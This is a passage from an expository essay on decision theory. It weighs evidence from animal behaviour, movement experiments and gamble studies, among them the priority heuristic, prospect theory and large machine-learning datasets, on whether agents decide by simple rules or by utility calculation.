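Suppose an ant walks 40 centimetres on its first visit to a site and 30 on its second. It should cross its first trail about 76 times if the site covers 10 square centimetres, and about 153 times if it covers 5. Halving the area should therefore double the crossings. In the experiments, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often in a site half the required size.

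The scout doesn't need to know the formula or measure the site's length, width or shape. If its walks are always about the same length, it only has to reject a site where it crosses its trail too often. This heuristic would mislead an ant whose first walk stayed in one corner, but it usually gives nearly the same answer as an exact measurement. The example is therefore of little help in deciding whether selection favours rules of thumb over accurate calculation, because here evolution has produced both in one procedure.

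### Jays, slime moulds and irrelevant options

Other animals choose in ways that seem to violate the axioms. Bateson et al. (2002) reported that the few early attempts to test animals for rationality had all found violations, among them Waite's work with gray jays. These birds live in northern forests and hide food for the winter. In one experiment, 12 wild jays in Ontario chose between two wire tubes with raisins inside. The tubes were closed at one end, so going further in was presumably more dangerous. There were three options:

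- a: one raisin, 28 centimetres into the tube
- b: two raisins, 42 centimetres in
- c: three raisins, 56 centimetres in

Each bird made 50 choices from each pair.

| Pair | Option preferred, on average | Number of birds choosing it more than half the time |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a, 71% | 12 of 12 |
| b and c | b, 82% | 12 of 12 |
| a and c | c, 52% | 5 of 12 |

A bird that prefers a to b and b to c should prefer a to c, and probably more strongly. None of the jays clearly preferred a to c. The experiment therefore showed that an expected preference was missing, but not that the birds' preferences formed a full cycle. Three birds leaned towards c, but correcting for the number of tests removes the evidence for this.

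A simple rule could produce these choices. A jay that takes the nearer food unless the other tube has at least two more raisins will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Thorstad's car buyer, who ignored price differences of less than $1,000, used a rule of the same form and became a money pump.

Slime moulds have no brain. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that spreads towards food, and according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, it consistently picks the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as food concentration, temperature or light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) asked whether organisms judge options by comparison because of how brains work, or whether this is a more basic feature of living things. They tested how adding a worse third option changed the mould's choices. Scientific American's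 *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that starved moulds choosing between two foods picked the better one much more often when the researchers added a third food that was worse than both.

This breaks a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a new option not change the preference between the old ones. Shafir, Waite and Smith found in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* that both species also break it. In some species a third option reverses the preference. In *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs*, Lea and Ryan played recorded calls to female frogs to simulate males. The females preferred caller B to caller A, but when an inferior caller C was added, they preferred A to B.

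A similar reversal in the roundworm *C. elegans* has a known cause. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that about twice as many worms approached one odour as another. With a third odour present, the numbers reversed, although only about 10 per cent of worms approached the third. The paper traces such effects to single sensory neurons, where one odour changes the response to another, so the result can be explained without any comparison of values.

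Some species choose consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, offered male flies females from several inbred lines. The males ranked the lines in a single transitive order, and their choices helped them have as many offspring as possible. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants also keep the same preferences in some situations when irrelevant sites are added to their options.

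A researcher might also create an inconsistency by accident. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that what an animal should choose depends on its condition as well as on the options. If a third option feeds a bird well during training, the bird may be less hungry in that part of the experiment, and that alone may change its preference between the other two.

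### A cycle that earns more food

Even a true cycle of preferences isn't always a mistake. In the winter feeding model described earlier, an animal's best policy was cyclic because the option it didn't take insured it against starvation. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that a cycle can be best even for an animal that only maximizes its rate of food gain. This is because the foods available now can be a sign of what will be available soon, which affects how valuable the animal's time is.

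In a simple example, a bird can eat a berry in one minute, a plum in two and a nut in three. The berry provides 6 units of energy, the plum 9 and the nut 12. Whenever the bird finds two of these together, it can eat only one, and it spends whatever remains of three minutes looking for other food. Plums grow only in rich places, where other food provides 4 units a minute, compared with 2 in places without plums.

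| Foods on offer | Energy from the first in three minutes | Energy from the second in three minutes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry or plum | 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 | 9 + 1 × 4 = 13 | Berry |
| Plum or nut | 9 + 1 × 4 = 13 | 12 | Plum |
| Nut or berry | 12 | 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 | Nut |

The bird should choose the berry over the plum, the plum over the nut, and the nut over the berry. When plums are around, it does best to eat something quick and keep searching. Without plums there is less to find, so it should take the large, slow meal.

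If a researcher offers the same pairs in a laboratory where other food always brings in 2 units a minute, then over three minutes the berry is worth 10 units, the plum 11 and the nut 12, whatever else is on offer. A bird that keeps to its old rule will lose 1 unit by choosing the berry over the plum and another by choosing the plum over the nut. The researcher will see inconsistent preferences that lose it food, but the bird is using the best rule for a world in which plums mean that food is plentiful.

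The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives a human parallel. A property developer renovates one house at a time, and some houses take longer than others. She might prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale, but if a third house, C, is also for sale, A might be the best one to buy.

Starlings show a similar mismatch in experiments. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let the birds choose between options that delivered food after a delay, with different probabilities. One option also signalled straight away whether food was coming. The birds couldn't use this information, but they strongly preferred this option even though it delivered food less often. The preference disappeared when the signal came just before the outcome.

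Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated that the birds' preferences would maximize their gains if the birds could act on the information, as a predator does when it gives up a chase it can't win. Suppose finding prey takes 2 seconds and a chase takes 10. The predator catches one kind of prey half the time but can't tell how a chase will end. It catches the other kind only a fifth of the time but knows at once whether it will succeed.

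- Prey of the first kind yields 0.5 catches every 12 seconds, or 2.5 a minute.
- Prey of the second kind takes 2 seconds plus a fifth of 10 seconds, or 4 seconds on average, if the predator abandons hopeless chases. It yields 0.2 catches in that time, or 3 a minute.
- If the predator has to finish every chase, the second kind yields only 1 catch a minute.

The starlings were in the position of a predator that has to finish every chase, but they chose as if they could abandon it.

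Such explanations are easy to invent after the fact, and the model with plums doesn't show that the jays' choices were adaptive. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues accept that one possible adaptive explanation doesn't rule out others. They propose raising groups of animals in environments that change at different rates and checking whether different biases develop. They also expect some biases to be stronger in species that eat fruit or nectar, which come in short-lived clumps, than in grazing animals, whose food is more stable.

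The existing comparisons between species are hard to interpret. Honeybees that have learned to expect a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent solution than bees that have only known the weaker one. Researchers have found similar effects in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The difference could come from how these animals live, or from nervous systems they inherited from distant ancestors.

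### Near-optimal movement and its critics

Some of the best evidence for accurate calculation comes from human movement. In 2004, the neuroscientists Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the fingertip, but the experimenters shifted it sideways by a varying distance that averaged 1 centimetre. Halfway through the reach, the cursor appeared briefly, sometimes sharp and sometimes blurred.

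An ideal agent would combine the glimpse with what she has learned about the usual shift, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If U is the variance of the shifts and G is the variance of the error in the glimpse, her best estimate of the shift is

(G × usual shift + U × glimpsed shift) ÷ (G + U).

Suppose U is 0.25 and the glimpse suggests a shift of 2 centimetres. If G is also 0.25, she should estimate 1.5 centimetres, halfway between the glimpse and the average. If blurring raises G to 0.75, she should estimate 1.25 centimetres.

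People behaved much like this ideal agent, relying more on the usual shift as the glimpse became more blurred. They couldn't have learned a separate correction for each level of blur by trial and error, because they saw where their reach had ended only on the sharpest trials. This suggests that the nervous system represents uncertainty in some form and uses it, which makes the result stronger evidence about the mechanism than a good average result would be.

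Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison replied to this kind of claim in 2018 with a survey of experiments in which people's perceptual decisions fell short of the ideal. For example, when one of two images appears more often than the other, people shift their answers towards the common one, but usually by less than they should. Rahnev and Denison also pointed out that what counts as optimal depends on what a researcher assumes about people's prior beliefs, their sensory noise and how much they want to avoid each kind of error. They recommended that researchers spend less effort asking whether perception is optimal and more building models that predict both good and bad performance.

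The two sets of findings are compatible. People reach for things thousands of times a week and get immediate feedback, so both selection and learning have had many chances to improve reaching. Few people have had comparable practice at classifying faint patterns on a screen. Near-optimal performance in reaching also gives little reason to expect the same accuracy when someone chooses a pension.

### Different mechanisms with the same result

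The fruit flies, the ants and the people reaching for targets all support the third step as far as outcomes are concerned, because they show evolved agents getting good results in tasks that matter to them. Even a good outcome isn't guaranteed, though, since evolution's search is intractable. Inferring how an agent decides from how well it does is much harder.

*Learning, exploitation and bias in games* illustrates the difficulty with an example from dating. A man might ask a woman out because he overestimates his attractiveness, or because he is willing to ask even though he knows he isn't very attractive. If the result is the same, selection does not favor one over the other.

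Errors can also cancel out. *Evolved Bayesians will be biased*, a forum post, imagines someone who overestimates both how dangerous snakes are and how well he can dodge them. Suppose a snake will really strike 10 per cent of the time and he can dodge half its strikes, so his risk of a bite is 5 per cent. If he believes that it will strike 25 per cent of the time and that he can dodge 80 per cent of strikes, he also puts the risk at 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 per cent, and is as careful as he should be. If he learns how often snakes really strike but still overestimates his dodging, he will put the risk at 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent and take too many chances. The post offers no evidence that human biases cancel like this, but the arithmetic shows why good decisions don't require accurate beliefs.

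The plum-eating bird's choices could also come from more than one mechanism. It might estimate how much food is nearby and calculate the value of each minute, or it might follow the rule "If you see a plum, take the quicker food; otherwise take the bigger one." It would make the same three choices either way, so the fact that they maximize its food supply isn't evidence of calculation, nor is the cycle in its preferences evidence of a crude rule.

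Researchers can distinguish such mechanisms only in situations where they lead to different behaviour, and these situations are often unnatural. If someone wiped away a random half of a rock ant's trail between its two visits, the ant should cross the trail half as often and treat the site as twice its real size. An ant that measured length and width would not make this error. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their starlings, where researchers can learn more about how a bird values information from its losing choices than from its successful ones.

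## Whether people's choices fit rules or utilities

Experimenters can tell people, but not starlings, the exact prizes and probabilities of a gamble, so psychologists have mostly used such gambles to compare theories of human choice. Any such theory should predict which gamble people pick. If it is also meant to describe the steps they go through, it should predict what they look at and how long they take to choose.

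### Two problems that no utility function fits

Kahneman and Tversky published these two problems in 1979.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Problem 2 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% |
| | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

Most people choose the sure 3,000 in the first problem and the chance of 4,000 in the second. To see whether someone who makes both choices could be maximizing expected utility, we can set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Her first choice then implies

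u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000),

and her second implies

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Multiplying both sides of the second line by 4 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first line. No utility function fits both choices, whatever her attitude to risk.

A one-in-four chance of playing the first problem amounts to the second problem, a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The independence axiom therefore requires people to choose the same way in both. If the same people answered both problems, at least 45 per cent of them (80 + 65 − 100) broke the axiom. Savage would have told them to change one of their answers, but a descriptive theory has to predict the answers they gave.

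Prospect theory does this by replacing probabilities with decision weights. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, a person gives too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. With their estimates, a prize of 4,000 is worth 1.288 times as much as a prize of 3,000, and chances of 80, 25 and 20 per cent get weights of 0.607, 0.291 and 0.261. If we count the sure 3,000 as 1, the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.78, so she takes the sure prize. In the second problem, the chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 and the chance of 4,000 is worth 0.261 × 1.288 = 0.34, so she takes the chance of 4,000. She still weighs every outcome and adds up the results, as in a utility calculation.

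### The priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, explain the same choices without any weighing or adding. According to their rule, someone choosing between two gambles with possible gains follows these steps:

1. She compares the smallest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, she takes the gamble with the better smallest prize and stops.
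2. Otherwise she compares the chances of getting the smallest prize. If these differ by at least 10 percentage points, she takes the gamble with the lower chance and stops.
3. Otherwise she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

She rounds a tenth of the largest prize to the nearest of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on. The next table applies the rule to Kahneman and Tversky's problems, where that tenth is 400 and rounds to 500.

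| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest prizes | 3,000 and 0 differ by more than 500: stop | 0 and 0: go on |
| Chances of the smallest prize | Not needed | 75% and 80% differ by only 5 points: go on |
| Largest prizes | Not needed | 4,000 beats 3,000 |
| Choice | 3,000 for certain | 20% chance of 4,000 |

Both choices match the majority's. The rule also predicts the usual answers to Allais's gambles. It works the same way for losses, starting with the smallest loss, so it leads people to gamble where prospect theory would explain their choice as an attempt to avoid a loss.

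Brandstätter and colleagues based the order of the steps on earlier research and a small experiment of their own. They gave 41 students gambles with equal smallest prizes, so that the second and third steps led to different choices. One choice was between a 50 per cent chance of €500 and a 10 per cent chance of €2,500. On average, 81 per cent chose the gamble with the better chance of winning something.

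They then tested the rule on 260 problems from four earlier studies, counting a prediction as correct if it matched the majority's choice.

| Model | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Priority heuristic | 87% |
| Security-potential/aspiration theory | 79% |
| Cumulative prospect theory (the 1992 version) | 77% |
| Transfer-of-attention-exchange model | 69% |
| Always taking the better smallest prize | 49% |

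The three models below the priority heuristic are modifications of expected utility with three to six adjustable numbers. Brandstätter and colleagues estimated these numbers from one set of problems and used them to predict choices in another. When they instead fitted and tested prospect theory on the same problems, it matched 87, 91 and 99 per cent of majority choices in three of the sets, compared with 87, 89 and 85 per cent for the priority heuristic. Prospect theory is flexible enough to describe these choices, but its estimates carry over badly from one set to another. The priority heuristic has no adjustable numbers to estimate, which gives it the same kind of advantage that take-the-best has with small samples.

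### Where the rule breaks down

The rule fails when one gamble is obviously better. Suppose someone can choose between a 74 per cent chance of 88 and an 86 per cent chance of 19. The smallest prize in both gambles is 0, and the chances of getting it are 26 and 14 per cent. Because these differ by 12 points, the rule picks the chance of 19, although its expected value is 16.3, against 65.1 for the other gamble. Most people chose the chance of 88.

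Brandstätter and colleagues examined this weakness with another 450 problems. In the quarter of problems where the two expected values were closest, the priority heuristic predicted the majority choice at least 16 percentage points more often than any rival. It did only slightly better than chance in the quarter where they were furthest apart. When one expected value was more than about twice the other, predicting that people would choose the option with the higher value worked about as well as any more complicated model.

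This pattern fits fairly well with the argument that people use rules to save effort, because a crude rule loses little on average when two gambles have nearly the same expected value. But a person has to know whether the expected values are close before she can decide whether to use the rule. Brandstätter and colleagues suggest that she may first look for one difference that is much larger than the others, so that she would not have to calculate both expected values.

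They also accept that some people like risk and may look at the largest prize first, and that small stakes may lead others to do the same. A rule that predicts what most people choose may therefore describe only some people's choices. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (Pachur et al., 2018) reports that cumulative prospect theory predicts individual choices relatively well.

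### Tests that separate the theories

The priority heuristic and prospect theory predict the same choices in Kahneman and Tversky's two problems, so those problems can't show whether people use the heuristic or weigh outcomes as prospect theory describes. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Do People Make Decisions Under Risk Based on Ignorance?*, suspected that much of the heuristic's success came from problems like these. Their three studies included problems for which the two theories predict different choices. The heuristic predicted choices well when its predictions matched those of prospect theory and very badly when they didn't. Decision times and the information people looked up also fitted prospect theory better.

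Michael Birnbaum, who developed the transfer-of-attention-exchange model, tested the rule differently. In *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* (2008), he asked 167 students to choose between urns that each held 100 tickets printed with prizes. The two choices below have the same prizes and differ only in the number of tickets for each prize.

| | Safe urn | Risky urn | Expected values |
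|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 90 tickets for $50, 10 for $20 | 90 tickets for $100, 10 for $5 | $47 and $90.50 |
| Second choice | 10 tickets for $50, 90 for $20 | 10 tickets for $100, 90 for $5 | $23 and $14.50 |

The smallest prizes differ by $15 in both choices, which is more than a tenth of $100, so someone using the priority heuristic would take the safe urn both times without looking at the number of tickets, whereas someone who weighs prizes by their chances may well take the risky urn in the first choice and the safe one in the second. Across ten pairs of this type, Birnbaum found that the number of tickets strongly affected how people chose between the same prizes. This counts against any rule that considers one feature at a time and stops, because the importance of a $50 difference in prizes depended on how likely the prizes were.

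Other experiments also conflict with prospect theory. In one of Birnbaum's earlier problems, urn A has 85 marbles worth $100, 10 worth $50 and 5 worth $50, while urn B has 85 worth $100, 10 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. Of the people he asked, 63 per cent chose B. He then merged the marbles with equal prizes, so that A had 85 marbles worth $100 and 15 worth $50, and B had 95 worth $100 and 5 worth $7. The chance of each prize stayed the same, but only 20 per cent chose B. The priority heuristic predicts A both times, and neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory allows the switch. Birnbaum's model can predict the switch because it gives an outcome more total weight when the problem lists that outcome in several parts.

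Cycles are another test. The priority heuristic works like the rule of Thorstad's car buyer, so it predicts cyclic preferences in some sets of gambles. Tversky had used such a set in 1969:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 29% |
| B | $4.75 | 33% |
| C | $4.50 | 38% |
| D | $4.25 | 42% |
| E | $4.00 | 46% |

The chances of winning differ by only 4 or 5 percentage points between neighbouring gambles, so the rule picks the one with the larger prize, which means A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But A and E differ by 17 points, so it picks E over A. In Tversky's data, 65 to 75 per cent of choices between neighbours matched the rule, as did 63 per cent of choices between A and E. Birnbaum (2010) looked for cycles that a rule of this type predicts and did not find them. He also found systematic violations of three other properties that such rules imply.

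*How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, by Klaus Fiedler, tested the rule's steps directly by varying each of its three reasons independently. If people follow the rule, the chances of the smallest prizes should affect their choices only when those prizes are close in size. The chances had a strong effect whether or not the prizes were close, and the rule predicted choices only about as well as guessing.

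The rule's defenders replied to Birnbaum that his problems had triggered other heuristics from the adaptive toolbox. People might pick the obviously better gamble, round similar prizes together, or use a different rule when two outcomes are equally likely. The defenders may be right, but Birnbaum objects that nobody has specified how a person decides which rule to use, and that theorists infer the conditions for using each rule from the data, just as they fit the adjustable numbers in a utility model. Until the toolbox includes a rule for choosing among rules, a theorist can answer almost any failed prediction by adding another heuristic.

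### Changing method when time is short

People do change how they decide, and this is better supported than the priority heuristic. Suppose someone has to choose among four gambles, each with four possible prizes, and needs 2 seconds to read and weigh each prize. A full evaluation takes 32 seconds. If she has only 15, she will finish one gamble and most of the second, and will know nothing about the other two. If she instead compares all four gambles on their most likely prize, she needs 8 seconds.

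John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied choices between gambles under time pressure in 1988. In their computer simulations, several heuristics beat a weigh-and-add method that ran out of time, but no single heuristic did well in every kind of problem. They also ran experiments in which people opened boxes on a screen to see the prizes and probabilities. With a limit of 25 seconds, people mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective. With 15 seconds, they also moved towards comparing the gambles on one feature at a time.

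Someone who always used one rule would take the same steps faster, or stop partway through. The experiments therefore count against any theory that people follow a single fixed procedure, whether the priority heuristic or a complete calculation of expected utility. They support the view that people choose their methods by weighing accuracy against effort. A defender of the toolbox can accept this, but must then explain why people switch methods when they do.

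Resource-rational analysis derives heuristics from the time and effort that thinking takes. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) explains that a researcher can treat thinking as a series of decisions about what to consider next and when to stop. For example, suppose a person is choosing between two gambles on the colour of a ball, which is red with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise blue. Each gamble pays between 0 and 10 for each colour. She looks up the prizes for red and finds that the first gamble pays 7 and the second pays 4, which gives the first a lead of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The prizes for blue can change the comparison by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she should stop looking. If the colours were equally likely, the lead would be only 1.5 and the prizes for blue could change the comparison by up to 5, so looking further might be worth the effort.

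In 2024, Paul Krueger and colleagues used machine learning to derive the best heuristics for many kinds of risky choice and compared them with what people did in a large experiment. The method produced some known heuristics and some new ones. People adapted their strategies to the problems and generally used their effort well, although they didn't take full advantage of each problem's structure. Frederick Callaway and colleagues found something similar for planning in 2022. They had people look for the best route through a series of payoffs, and the order in which people inspected the payoffs broadly matched the best strategy when each step of thought counts against the total payoff. That strategy matched people's behavior better than any single heuristic did, but people also departed from it in systematic ways.

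These two studies favour the third position over both rivals because they predict which shortcut people use in which problem. They also largely avoid the objection that a researcher can choose assumptions about mental effort afterwards to fit whatever people do, since the same assumptions have to explain behaviour in many different problems. The remaining departures from the predictions show that people's shortcuts are good but not the best available under those assumptions.

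### Nearly ten thousand gambles

Most of these experiments used a few dozen or a few hundred problems, often designed to expose a particular theory's failures. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as any earlier study of risky choice. They trained neural networks to find the best possible version of each type of theory. For expected utility, for example, the network could learn any utility function, but it had to multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results. The researchers tested each version on problems not used in training.

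| Type of theory | Majority preferences predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network could use any information about either gamble in any way. It outperformed expected utility and prospect theory largely because it let the value of a prize depend on the prizes in the other gamble, whereas those theories value each gamble separately.

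The mixture model does almost as well and is fairly easy to understand. It has two utility functions, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of weighting probabilities, one of which exaggerates small chances. How it mixes them depends on both gambles. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model skips this calculation and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one. It also predicted individuals' choices slightly better than prospect theory did.

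Expected utility predicts choices better here than its record on famous paradoxes suggests. With a well-chosen utility function, it predicts the majority's preference in about four problems out of five, and the best network improves on that by only about three and a half percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems shows that the theory is false as a description of everyone's choices, but in many problems across a wide range, its errors don't matter. This gives some support to economists who use expected utility as an as-if model. The mixture is also an as-if model, and Peterson and colleagues say that it needs further work to become a model of how people think.

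The model switches between utility functions, which fits better with people having several methods than with everyone using one. The largest and smallest prizes were among the best predictors of which function it used, and the priority heuristic also uses these prizes. But the model blends its functions and uses all the outcomes, so it doesn't support a rule that stops after one reason.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply outside the dataset. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* reports that some of the neural networks that best predicted the 2021 choices failed to predict choices in smaller psychological experiments. A network can learn how people choose in general, but it can also learn the habits of one group of participants or the peculiarities of one way of presenting gambles.

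Marcel Binz and colleagues later introduced a much broader model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a language model on more than 10 million human choices from 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than most specialized psychological models did. Critics doubt that it decides as people do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, for instance, replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to pick one particular answer. Centaur often still chose the answers that would have been right in the original task, whereas a person who understood the new instructions would have obeyed them.

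Asking a model to explain its predictions doesn't establish how people decide. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to reason in words before predicting choices from Peterson's dataset. Its reasoning included dozens of mechanisms, such as anchoring, risk-seeking and simplification. These ideas were useful for predicting people's choices, but the people may have used none of them.

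### Telling procedures apart

People, like the plum-eating bird, could reach the same choices by different procedures, and in some cases we can prove it. Suppose one gamble offers a prize x with a probability of p, and the other offers a smaller prize y with a higher probability q. Someone compares the prizes, compares the chances, and goes by whichever differs more. If she measures differences by ratios, she takes the larger prize when

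x ÷ y > q ÷ p,

which is the same condition as p × x > q × y. She therefore always chooses the gamble with the higher expected value, without working out the value of either. With the chance of 88 and the chance of 19, one prize is 4.6 times the other and one probability is only 1.16 times the other, so she takes the chance of 88.

*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* proposes a general heuristic in which a person finds the feature on which two options differ most and takes the option that is better on that feature. Many of her choices will look as if she had calculated utilities.

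Some evidence favours the defenders of simple rules. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* describes an experiment in which Edward Cokely and Colleen Kelley asked people to report their thoughts as they chose. They concluded that "expected-value choices rarely resulted from expected-value calculations". People said things like "$900 is a lot more than $125", or dismissed a 30 per cent chance as something that wouldn't happen. However, people may not be able to report everything that affects their choices.

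Records of where people look give a more direct test. Someone who multiplies each prize by its probability should look back and forth between the two, while someone who follows the priority heuristic should mostly look across from one gamble to the other, comparing smallest prizes and then their chances. Johnson (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that the heuristic explains some of the attention people pay to different outcomes, but not their frequent moves between outcomes and probabilities. This suggests that people combine prizes with chances in some way. It doesn't show that they multiply, since anyone who reads one gamble before comparing it with another is likely to read each prize together with its chance.

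Decision times can also be explained in more than one way. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students and found that they took longer when the priority heuristic would need three reasons than when it would need one. For gambles with two outcomes, the median was 10.1 seconds with three reasons and 9.3 with one. For gambles with five outcomes, it was 11.8 seconds with three reasons and 10.3 with one. These results fit the heuristic, but a person who weighs everything might also take longer over some of the three-reason problems because the gambles seem closer in value. The difference was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when the expected values were far apart and when the gambles involved losses.

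The dispute has continued into 2026. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* examines whether heuristics are counterexamples to the view that people value all their options on a single scale. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) compares weighing all of an option's features with using heuristics that vary from one choice to the next.

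These two methods can be hard to distinguish even over many choices. Suppose one flat is cheaper and another is closer to work. A renter who decides on rent alone 70 per cent of the time, and on the commute alone otherwise, picks the cheaper flat in 70 per cent of such choices. A renter who weighs both features, with some random error, might do the same. But if the rent on the cheaper flat drops a lot, the first renter will still choose it 70 per cent of the time, while the second will choose it more often.

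## What the argument means for the study of decision theory

Even if psychologists establish that people, like other finite agents, decide by local rules, theorists could still disagree about what follows for decision theory. Some would say that nothing changes, because the theory is meant for evaluating choices, not for describing how people make them. Others would keep expected utility as an ideal that people should approximate as closely as they can, and still others would replace it with a standard that limited agents can meet. A more radical proposal is to evaluate the rules behind choices instead of the individual choices.

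### Judging acts without guiding them

Moral philosophers have had much the same argument about act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could follow it. If someone is drowning, a bystander who stops to compare the consequences of helping and not helping has in effect chosen not to help. She also faces a regress of deciding how to decide, because calculating is itself an act whose consequences she would have to weigh.

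Utilitarians usually replied that people can rely on rules of thumb, such as "Keep your promises". The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought a utilitarian should follow such rules when she has no time to think, or when the benefit of thinking would not justify the time. Critics answered that she still has to decide in each case whether to follow the rule or think for herself, so the regress returns.

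Bales, in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), argued that these objections confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. The critics had shown that utilitarian calculation is often a bad procedure, but Bales was defending act utilitarianism only as an account of which acts are right. On that account, a bystander who jumps in without thinking to save a drowning swimmer does the right thing, because the rescue does more good than anything else she could have done.

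Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, extended the distinction to a whole way of life. *The Alienation Objection* describes his "sophisticated consequentialist" as someone committed to living in the way that does the most good but not especially concerned to think in those terms. She might visit a friend in hospital simply because she likes him. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules. An act utilitarian can accept that advice and still deny that the rules make acts right.

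Defenders of expected utility take the same position when they treat the theory only as a standard for judging choices. None of the evidence about jays, ants or gamblers counts against this defence.

The parallel with ethics is not exact, because Bales was defending a theory that judges acts by their actual consequences, whereas expected utility depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the walker thinks the chance of rain is only 1 per cent, leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked. Her choice was wrong judged by its actual consequences but right judged by expected utility, since leaving the umbrella had an expected utility of 9.9 and taking it had one of 8.

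Under expected utility theory, a walker can be rational without knowing whether it will rain, but Savage's bettor can't be fully rational without knowing a remote digit of π, even though she may be no more able to work out the digit than the walker is to foresee the rain. A defender of the theory who excuses ignorance of the weather but not of arithmetic needs a reason for the difference, and it isn't enough to say that the theory was never a procedure.

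### Whether an unreachable standard gives guidance

Some philosophers think the main purpose of decision theory is to guide people. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, argues that "epistemic oughts imply epistemic cans", so agents have no obligation to follow a theory if they can't supply the information it requires.

Shaffer illustrates the problem with Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. To compare these acts, she has to know what each would cause if the egg were good and if it were bad. Shaffer argues that no existing version of decision theory has a coherent way to assign probabilities to claims about what an act would cause. His argument is about knowledge of causes, but the same principle applies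 to computation, because an agent can't have a duty to act on the result of a calculation she can't finish.

A defender can reply that a choice may be wrong without anyone being to blame. A chess player who misses a forced win thirty moves long has made a worse move than she could have, but nobody would call her careless.

However, the people who judge choices are finite too. A spectator with a strong chess program can see that one move was worse than another without knowing which move was best. If nobody can find the best option, nobody can say how far a choice fell short of it. Expected utility is still useful for comparing two options, or two procedures, whose results someone can estimate. The designer of the mail sorter used it this way, and so can someone who reviews her own habits once a year. In large problems, then, this defence supports using expected utility to make comparisons,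 but critics can make little use of the optimum.

### Getting closer to the ideal

People might also use a standard they can't meet to decide how to improve. Staffel defends a version of this view for degrees of belief in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Her result about accuracy gives people a reason to become less inconsistent even if they can't become fully consistent, and avoiding betting losses is another reason.

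Someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and no rain 50 per cent likely should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and pay $1 between them, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If she lowers each probability by five points, she loses only 10 cents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response to Savage's worry about π keeps the classical standard and adds an index of how incoherent a person's beliefs are.

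An agent can meet one more requirement of decision theory and be worse off. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may not make it better off. Economists call this the problem of the second best.

The axioms of decision theory have the same problem. Suppose Thorstad's car buyer still prefers car A to car B and car B to car C, but can't decide between A and C. When she can't decide, she keeps the car she has. She violates both completeness and transitivity. Now suppose she makes herself choose and settles on C because it is cheaper. She now satisfies completeness and violates only transitivity. The table shows what happens when the dealer offers her the same exchanges as before, starting with car C.

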